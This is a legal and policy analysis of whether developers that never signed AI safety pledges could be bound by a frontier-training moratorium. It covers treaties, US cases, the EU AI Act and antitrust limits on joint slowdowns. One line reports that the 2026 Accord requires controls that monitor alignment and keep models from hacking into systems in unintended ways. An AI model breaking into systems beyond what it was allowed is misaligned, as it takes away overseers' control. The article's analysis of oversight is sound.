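# Can an AI Developer That Has Not Signed a Safety Pledge Be Bound by a Multilateral Moratorium?

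## What are safety pledges and moratoria, and which developers have signed?

An AI safety pledge is a developer's public, voluntary promise about how it will handle the risks of its AI models. Developers have made several since 2023, alone and in groups. The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed on 29 September 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026).

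The Accord does not bind Microsoft or Amazon. That matters fairly little while the promise concerns audits, but it would matter a great deal if the signatories had promised to stop training new models, because a company that kept training them could catch up with or pass the signatories. Whether an agreement to stop can bind a developer that never agreed to it depends on the agreement's legal form and on the country where the developer works.

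A moratorium is an agreement to halt a defined activity for a set period or until certain conditions hold. In frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building their successors, the activity would be training above some limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a single model. Pacing is looser. Developers deliberately slow the growth of capabilities but keep training, perhaps by leaving longer gaps between large training runs. Inspectors could in principle check whether a developer has trained above a moratorium's cap. Pacing leaves far more room to argue about who is going too fast, because everyone is still training.

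The Accord contains neither. One signatory, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, has called for slowing AI's advance (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but the text includes no such step. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Five kinds of instrument

A promise of restraint can be a developer's own policy, a joint pledge, a contract, a statute or a treaty, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

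A developer can adopt its own safety policy without anyone else's consent. This is usually a safety framework, a document describing how the company will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply based on the results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. A company that breaks its own policy can expect criticism, and possibly a legal claim from investors or customers whom the policy misled, but outsiders generally have no right to make the company follow it.

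In a joint pledge, several developers publicly make the same promise, often with a government as host. Each developer consents only for itself. The shared text makes it easier to compare the companies' conduct. Backing out in front of governments and rivals also harms a company's reputation more than quietly editing a document would, but the penalty is still only reputational. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

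If one party breaks a valid contract, the other can sue for damages and sometimes for a court order to perform the contract. But a contract imposes duties only on the parties that made it. If competition law allowed it, two developers could contract with each other to stop training, but a third that had refused to join would have no duty under that contract to stop.

A statute binds companies whether or not they consent to it. Once a legislature passes the law, it applies to everyone within the state's jurisdiction, which is its legal power to make and enforce rules over persons, places and conduct. Breaking the law can lead to fines, court orders or, under some laws, prison. In July 2025, for example, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Euronews (2025) noted that the company would still have to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is a statute.

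Treaties bind the states that consent to them. If a state breaks one, the others can protest, suspend some of their own obligations, take lawful countermeasures or, where the state has accepted a court's jurisdiction, bring a case. Companies are normally not parties to treaties. They are usually bound instead by an implementing law, a national statute that turns the state's duty into a duty of companies and individuals. The treaty ranks above the statute because it can commit many legislatures at once.

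Everything that AI developers have so far signed together belongs near the bottom of this order.

### What the joint pledges contain

The first large safety pledge came from the Biden White House. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, none of which would stop a company from building a model. The policy archive AGORA reproduces them in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) against theft, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways of marking AI-generated content and publish what their systems can and cannot do. The last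 two commitments were to research social risks and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration described the commitments as a bridge to government action. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) states that the companies intended them to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

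The Frontier AI Safety Commitments come closest of the pledges to a promise to stop. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI followed in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

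Signatories to the Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives in full, commit to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including, as appropriate, before and during training. They also commit to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches them. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

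This promise to stop covers development as well as release, but each company promises only for itself. The company chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judges whether a model has reached them. Two signatories can therefore choose quite different thresholds, and if one stops, the others have no duty to stop too. The text also lets organisations change their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

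The 2026 Accord is much shorter. Its signatories promise four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them at length:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
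- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, and said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually. The document includes no penalties, and NDTV Profit noted that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) states that the document has no timeline, and cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was its main author.

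The Accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny. Seoul signatories need only consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". But the Accord is weaker on stopping, because it has no thresholds and its signatories do not promise to hold back any model, however badly an audit turns out.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that signatories can use the code to show compliance with the AI Act, while other companies have to show compliance by other means.

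In China, seventeen companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. They promised safety teams, testing before release, protection of data and infrastructure, openness about a model's limits, and safety research. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the wording close enough to that of the Seoul commitments to suggest direct inspiration. It also found that the Seoul text centres on red lines and what a company does on reaching them, while the Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models. A follow-up framework of July 2025 added frontier risks and international cooperation, according to the Chinese news item *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025).

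### Who has signed what

The table covers thirteen developers and these five documents. The EU column uses the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the Commission keeps updating. The Chinese column includes only the first signatories, as listed in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), and the Accord column shows who signed on the first day. AGORA's English translation calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest", but Singer confirms that DeepSeek signed.

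| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 | EU Code 2025 | Chinese commitments 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No (attended) | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No (attended) | Yes | No |
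| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No | No | No |

Whether a developer counts as a non-signatory depends on the pledge. Microsoft has not signed the Accord, but it signed the two earlier Western pledges and the EU Code. Meta drafted the Accord but turned down the Code. DeepSeek has signed a Chinese pledge but none of the Western ones. Only two of the thirteen developers appear on none of the lists: Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, and Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024.

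A "No" also doesn't explain why a company is missing. Meta refused the EU Code because it opposed at least this particular text. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures that went well beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Other absences have more ordinary explanations. Safe Superintelligence did not exist when the 2023 and Seoul signings took place, though it could have joined the Seoul list later, as four companies did. The Accord came out of a White House lunch for American executives, and the December 2024 commitments came from a Chinese industry body. The Seoul organisers had approached some of the missing Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer did not think their absence necessarily meant they were indifferent.

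Zhipu has signed neither the Accord nor the EU Code, but its chief executive, Peng Zhang, has signed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the statement, checked eight developers for its *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) and found no corporate leader at the other seven who had signed, though six staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had. Zhang's personal signature does not commit Zhipu to stopping anything. But judging developers' willingness by the Accord alone would class Zhipu as unwilling, even though its chief executive is the only one of the eight on record for a ban.

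None of the five documents is a moratorium, because none sets a level of computing power or capability above which all signatories stop. No moratorium on frontier AI is in force anywhere in autumn 2026. A developer that has signed all the Western pledges is as free to start its next large training run as one that has signed nothing, unless its own thresholds prevent it.

### Three positions for a developer that has not signed

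If a moratorium were adopted, the effect of not having signed a safety pledge would depend on where the developer is based. One example would be Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, if it still declined to make any pledge.

If China and the United States both joined a treaty that halts training above a limit, it would hardly matter that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has not signed a safety pledge. China's law carrying out the treaty would cover Moonshot along with every other company there. The effect on Moonshot would depend on whether China passed that law and whether officials enforced it.

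In another case, the United States and its allies join the moratorium and China stays out. China then has no treaty obligation to halt work or to restrain its companies, including Moonshot. The member states can try to influence Moonshot through things it needs from them, such as chips, customers or investment, but they cannot order it to stop work in Beijing.

In the last case, the six companies behind the Accord agree among themselves to pause, and no state is involved. Neither Moonshot nor Microsoft is a party, and a private agreement gives its members no authority over either company. The two are in the same legal position here, although Moonshot is in Beijing and Microsoft has its headquarters in the same country as all six signatories.

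## Can a treaty or a statute bind a developer that signed nothing?

A statute can bind a developer that has signed nothing, and a treaty can do so through a statute. Signing a pledge is not enough to bind a developer, because it gives no regulator or court the power to halt a training run.

A moratorium may fail to bind a developer because the state never joins, or joins and then passes no law. The developer may also be able to move its work beyond the reach of even a well-drafted law.

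### From a state's consent to a company's duty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for how states make treaties. Under Articles 11 to 16, a state can consent to a treaty by signing it, by ratifying it or in several other ways, depending on the treaty's terms. Major treaties usually require both signature and ratification, a later formal confirmation. Between the two, a state need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. For example, the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI in 2024, but the signature alone did not oblige the United States to carry it out.

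A state can also consent to only part of a treaty. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state attach reservations when it joins, unless the treaty forbids them or they would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose. A government might therefore be able to join a carelessly drafted moratorium while exempting, for example, its military laboratories.

Once a treaty is in force for a state, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges the state to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars the state from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. If a government ratifies a moratorium and its parliament then refuses to pass the implementing law, the state is in breach. Developers there can keep training models, since neither the treaty nor any statute prohibits developers from training them.

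The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this gap in Article VII, which is reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Each member state must prohibit "natural and legal persons" (individuals and organisations) anywhere on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, including through criminal law. It must also apply that criminal law to its citizens abroad, and must not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control.

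Each member then has to name a National Authority as its contact point with the other members and with the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW treats the duty to legislate as applying to every member. Members must report to it on the laws they have passed, so a government that has passed none must either say so or leave a visible gap in its reporting.

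The US President ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 with the Senate's consent. In 1998 Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which makes it a crime for any person to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon. A violator can go to prison for any term of years, or be sentenced to life imprisonment or death if someone dies. Chemical companies did not have to sign anything to be bound by these rules. The Department of Commerce collects declarations from them and helps manage international inspections of their plants.

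An AI moratorium could use the same design. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that borrows in part from the chemical convention. Member states would prohibit the development, possession and use of any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold", which would start at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up a training run. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, states would allow development but require developers to show that they follow safety rules. The ban would cover military as well as civilian systems, so it would also apply to government laboratories.

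Every obligation in the draft falls on "each State Party", and the states accept responsibility for regulating the developers under their jurisdiction. But the draft is less specific than Article VII about how they must do this. It calls for "appropriate measures" of enforcement but does not require criminal penalties, a national authority or rules for citizens working abroad. One government could threaten developers with prison and another with a small fine, and both could claim to comply.

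Miotti also expects the threshold to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If each cut were an amendment to the treaty, developers in different member states could end up under different caps, because under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention an amendment does not bind a member that has not accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Miotti proposes that a future international agency adjust the threshold instead, which would work only if states agreed to give the agency that power when they joined.

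### Why the United States would usually need a statute

Some constitutions make a treaty part of domestic law as soon as the state ratifies it. In the United States, a ratified moratorium could bind OpenAI or Google at once only if it were self-executing, meaning that it took effect as domestic law on ratification. The US Constitution calls treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", but US courts have long distinguished self-executing treaties from those that need an Act of Congress to take effect as domestic law.

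The leading modern case is the US Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had found that the United States violated a treaty on consular relations by failing to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their rights after arrest. It ruled that US courts had to review their convictions. José Medellín, on death row in Texas, was one of the 51. President George W. Bush sent his Attorney General a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the judgment, but the Texas courts refused.

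The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. It accepted that the United States had an international duty to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment. But it held that the judgment did not bind the Texas courts, because the relevant treaties were not self-executing and Congress had passed no law to implement them. The President could not make the judgment binding on his own, because turning such a treaty into domestic law is the job of Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August, while the United States was still under the international obligation.

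The wording that decided the case is common in treaties. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the justices read this as a promise of future action by the political branches. Miotti's draft has each state "undertake to prohibit" large training runs. A US court would very probably read that phrase the same way, so a developer could keep training until Congress acted. Negotiators could try to write a self-executing moratorium, but it would still need a regulator and a budget. US lawyers also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself.

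The decision left the President free to comply with a treaty by other lawful means. If an existing statute gave him power over some part of AI development, he could use it to support a moratorium. But the Court also noted that a later federal statute overrides an earlier treaty within the United States. The Senate could consent to a moratorium treaty one year, and Congress could pass a statute legalising training again in a later year. US courts would then apply the statute, even though the United States would be violating its treaty obligations to other countries.

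An implementing statute has limits too. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 chemical weapons Act, which defined toxic chemicals broadly enough to cover what she used.

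The Court threw out the chemical weapons conviction. States normally punish local assaults, and the justices would not assume that Congress meant to take over such cases unless it said so clearly. They did not decide whether Congress could have done so. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) likewise describes the ruling as one about what Congress intended rather than what the Constitution allows. *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), an older precedent that supports broad powers to implement treaties, therefore survived.

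A law against large training runs would be much easier to defend than the prosecution of Bond. Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity and staff bought across state and national borders, which brings it within Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce. The government had given up that argument in Bond's case. The ruling matters more for how the law is drafted. If the law banned "dangerous AI", a developer could argue that Congress never meant to include its model. Banning training above a stated number of operations would leave less room for that argument. Counting the operations would still require rules, for example on whether to add together several shorter runs that produce one model.

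### A state that has not consented

If China stayed out of a moratorium, the treaty would not oblige it to restrict Moonshot. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The scholarly commentary *Article 34* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. Article 35 still requires consent, but it allows an outside state to take on a particular obligation if the treaty's parties intend this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. China could in principle accept the cap on training this way without joining the rest of the treaty.

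McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They expect rival states to stay out, or to join and cheat, and conclude that the United States would restrict only itself. They are right in law that a treaty does not bind states that stay out. Whether China would refuse to join is a political question, and their example, a non-binding text on military AI that China declined to sign, is weak evidence for "never". China is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has binding duties and inspections. Their concern about cheating is harder to dismiss, because they think checking compliance would require deep access to models and code that neither companies nor governments want to give.

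A state that has not agreed to a treaty might still be bound in two ways. One is through customary international law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention does not prevent a treaty rule from becoming binding on outside states as custom. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice accepted that this could happen fairly quickly, but it required extensive and nearly uniform practice, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affected.

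For frontier AI, those states are mainly the United States and China, and neither has treated large training runs as unlawful. If one of them kept its developers training through a moratorium, its conduct would count against any claim that a custom existed. Most international lawyers also accept that a state that consistently objects while a custom is forming is not bound by it. So custom could not create the moratorium, but it could eventually help against a minor holdout after all the leading AI states had refrained from large training runs for years.

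The other route is a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. In April 2004 the Council adopted resolution 1540, which orders all states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No state had to ratify it, because UN members had already agreed, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. The resolution therefore required even countries that had refused to join the weapons treaties to adopt the same kind of national law that Article VII requires.

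To impose an AI moratorium, the UN Security Council would have to find a threat to the peace, as it did for weapons of mass destruction. Nine of its fifteen members would then have to vote in favor, with no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. In *Medellín*, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed to the United States' "unqualified right" to use its veto, even against a measure to enforce a judgment against it. If China or the United States stayed out of a moratorium to protect its developers, it would be unlikely to let the Council impose one.

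A Security Council resolution would be most useful if the United States and China had both agreed to a moratorium but a country without a veto had not. For example, G42, which signed the Seoul commitments, is based in the United Arab Emirates, and the Council could order the Emirates to legislate whether or not they had joined the treaty. It could not do the same to France, where Mistral is based, if France opposed the resolution, because France has a veto.

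Copying the text of resolution 1540 would also leave a large loophole. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A government could license its national AI company to train above the limit and then argue that the company fell outside the definition. An AI resolution would have to cover authorised companies and state laboratories explicitly. Even then, the developer would stop only if its own government passed and enforced a law, and resolution 1540 sets no automatic penalty for a government that does not.

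### Developers that move, rent or sell across borders

A member state's law may still apply to a developer based elsewhere if the state has a basis for jurisdiction. The firmest basis is territory, which lets a state regulate what people and companies do inside its borders. A state can also regulate its nationals abroad, and a company is usually a national of the state where it is incorporated. More controversially, some states claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, a US appeals court held that American competition law could apply to agreements that foreign aluminium producers made abroad, if the agreements were intended to affect imports into the United States and did so.

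These bases concern a state's power to make rules. Its power to enforce them is narrower, because it cannot send police or inspectors into another country without that country's permission. A fine on a foreign developer has little effect if the developer has no staff, property or customers in the country that imposes it.

Suppose the United States joins a moratorium, and a Californian developer moves to a country that has not joined, setting up a new company there and bringing most of its researchers. The US territorial ban would no longer cover the work, and the new company would not be American. A law modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would still cover the researchers who are US citizens, but the convention requires states to regulate acts abroad only by "natural persons", meaning individuals. A moratorium that copied this clause would not require states to regulate even their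 own companies' work overseas. States could choose to do so, and negotiators would be wise to require it.

Congress would also have to state that reach explicitly. In *Bond*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its presumption that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Congress did so for US nationals in the 1998 chemical weapons Act, which provides a model for the wording. American researchers who defied such a law would risk prosecution if they came home, though their foreign colleagues could continue the work.

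Training in a foreign data centre is easier to stop if the developer does not move abroad. A company in San Francisco that rents chips in a country outside the moratorium still has its engineers, executives and bank accounts in the United States. US law could forbid the company to order the training run, wherever the chips are. That ban might not reach a foreign subsidiary, which is legally a separate company, so the law would need to cover entities that an American parent owns or controls, as US sanctions on Cuba already do.

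If Moonshot rented chips in a member state, that state could order the data centre's operator to refuse any run above the limit. The state would not need authority over Moonshot, because the hardware and its operator would be on its territory.

A member state can also set conditions on foreign developers that sell into its market, as the EU's AI Act already does. *Article 2*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are established in the Union or in a third country. A member state of a moratorium could similarly refuse to admit any model trained above the limit. A foreign developer would lose customers, but its training in Beijing would not become unlawful under Chinese law, and a developer that cared more about capability than European sales could leave the market. McBride and Thierer observe that numerous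 AI companies have already withheld models from European consumers because of EU regulation. Export controls and sanctions can add pressure, but they do not make the treaty binding on the developer.

### AI laws that already cover non-signatories

The EU's AI Act also applies to developers that haven't signed its Code of Practice, including Meta, which refused to. The European Commission states in its questions and answers on the code, updated in July 2026, that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's general FAQ, and its duties under the Act stay the same.

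The Act sorts developers by what they build. All providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions on documentation for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including adversarial testing, reporting serious incidents and protecting against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category. This threshold is ten times the level at which Miotti's treaty would ban a model. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk, as the news site Arab48 noted in October 2026.

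Meta gave up a convenient way to prove that it complies with the Act when it refused to sign the code. A provider that hasn't signed has to report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the code. Such a provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the office knows less about how it works. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it can use the code to show compliance on safety but has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

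The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists model evaluations, restrictions on market access, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their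 training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office, so staying out of voluntary talks did not exempt them from formal requests. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine, and the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

Chinese companies were among the recipients, Arab48 reported. The Commission has not published the names, so it is not known whether DeepSeek or Moonshot received a request. The requests show the AI Office applying the Act to developers whose home state is not subject to EU law, though a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law. In extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. Those powers concern a model's availability in Europe, so the developer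 could keep running the model at home and start training the next one.

Some American state laws also cover developers that meet set thresholds, regardless of what they have signed. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Safety frameworks began as voluntary company policies, but California now requires them of these developers whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments or the White House Accord. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also cover developers by size or compute.

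None of these laws imposes a moratorium. The EU and the three states let a developer train a model of any size as long as it meets the duties that apply, most of which concern testing, disclosure and security. To turn one of these laws into a moratorium, legislators could keep much of its definition of who is covered, but they would have to ban training above some threshold.

European legislators are willing to prohibit some AI outright. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned companies from selling or using AI systems in the EU that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies to every provider on the EU market, whether or not it has signed anything. But it covers only particular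 uses and products, so a frontier developer can comply by adding safeguards and continue to train larger models.

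## Can developers that agree to slow down impose it on one that refuses?

Developers that agree to slow down cannot impose the slowdown on a company that refuses to join, because a contract binds only the companies that made it. An outsider could still accept a duty to stop through a different contract, for example by renting servers from a cloud provider whose terms limit training. The members' influence therefore depends on what the outsider needs from them. In the United States, they could break antitrust law by using that influence together, and possibly by agreeing to slow down at all.

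### What the members could withhold

Signatories could apply the most pressure through chips and cloud computing, because nobody can train a frontier model without them. Nvidia, an Accord signatory, is the leading supplier of AI chips. Google, another signatory, rents out chips it designs itself, and in 2025 it announced that Safe Superintelligence was using them. A start-up like Safe Superintelligence would have trouble replacing both suppliers at once.

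Microsoft and Amazon would be much harder to pressure. Both run large clouds and design some of their own chips, though they also buy from Nvidia. They supply computing power to signatories, Microsoft to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic, so they could retaliate if the signatories tried to cut them off. Microsoft also has a stake in OpenAI, which aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts at roughly 27%.

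Members could also deny non-members access to their models, which other developers use to write code or generate training data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Losing access would slow a developer that relies on rivals' models, but the developer could keep training if it had enough chips.

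Large customers could buy only from developers that had joined the pause, and insurers could decline to cover products built on other developers' models. This would reduce the outsider's sales, but it would have little effect on a company that relies on investors' money and has few customers.

Members could also try to hire away the outsider's researchers. Each can offer better pay on its own, and researchers can refuse to work for a developer they consider reckless. But members would risk an antitrust suit if they agreed to blacklist the outsider's staff. The US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies in 2010 over agreements not to recruit each other's employees, and the companies settled.

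### A joint slowdown as a restriction on output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means defendants cannot justify them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

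In an agreement to restrict output, competitors jointly limit how much they produce. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could also treat limits on the quality or pace of production as output restrictions, which would cover a joint AI slowdown. Amodei suggested in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that developers could coordinate on the computing power they use, the nature of their training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Rivals that agreed to limit any of these would give up a way to compete. Holland & Knight expects that a safety justification would be unlikely to save an agreement whose sole purpose was such a limit.

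A court might hesitate to treat the agreement as illegal per se, because judges usually reserve that treatment for kinds of agreement they know well. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among rivals, but it still ruled against the NCAA. AI developers would have a weaker claim to the rule of reason, because each can build a model without the others.

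A pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that defendants could argue that their agreement helped competition, but not that competition itself was bad for the public, even where the product could be dangerous.

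Developers defending a pause would make nearly the same argument as the engineers. They would do better to argue that common safety tests make their products more attractive to customers. That claim might justify joint testing, but it is a strained defence of an agreement to stop building better products.

Antitrust law also weakens the pact among its own members, because US courts generally refuse to order a company to comply with an agreement that illegally restrains trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic signed an unlawful agreement to stop training and OpenAI then resumed, Anthropic probably could not get a court to make OpenAI stop again.

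### A joint refusal to supply as a group boycott

A group boycott is an agreement among companies not to deal with another company, or to get its suppliers or customers not to deal with it. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court mostly limited per se treatment to boycotts by companies that have market power or control something their rivals need to compete. Courts judge other boycotts under the rule of reason.

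If the six Accord companies agreed that Nvidia and Google would supply no chips to Safe Superintelligence until it paused, the agreement would be close to the per se category, because competitors would be using control of an essential input to change a rival's behaviour. A good motive would probably not help them. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The designers said they were fighting piracy, but the Court held that this did not entitle them to police the trade by boycott.

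A company acting alone has more freedom, because section 1 applies only to agreements. Google could decide by itself to rent chips only to developers with a safety framework. Nvidia would have to be more careful, because section 2 of the Act restricts how a company may use monopoly power.

A supply contract with a single developer can also lead to a lawsuit. ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in October 2025, accusing it of forcing OpenAI to use its cloud exclusively, according to Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). They allege that this restricted OpenAI's output and kept ChatGPT's price up, according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims*. The case shows how a dispute over computing power can become an antitrust claim about restricted output, though it does not involve a boycott.

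Insurers are partly exempt from federal antitrust law for business that the states regulate. The exemption does not apply to boycotts or coercion, so insurers that agreed to refuse coverage to one developer could still face an antitrust claim.

### What the research joint venture law protects

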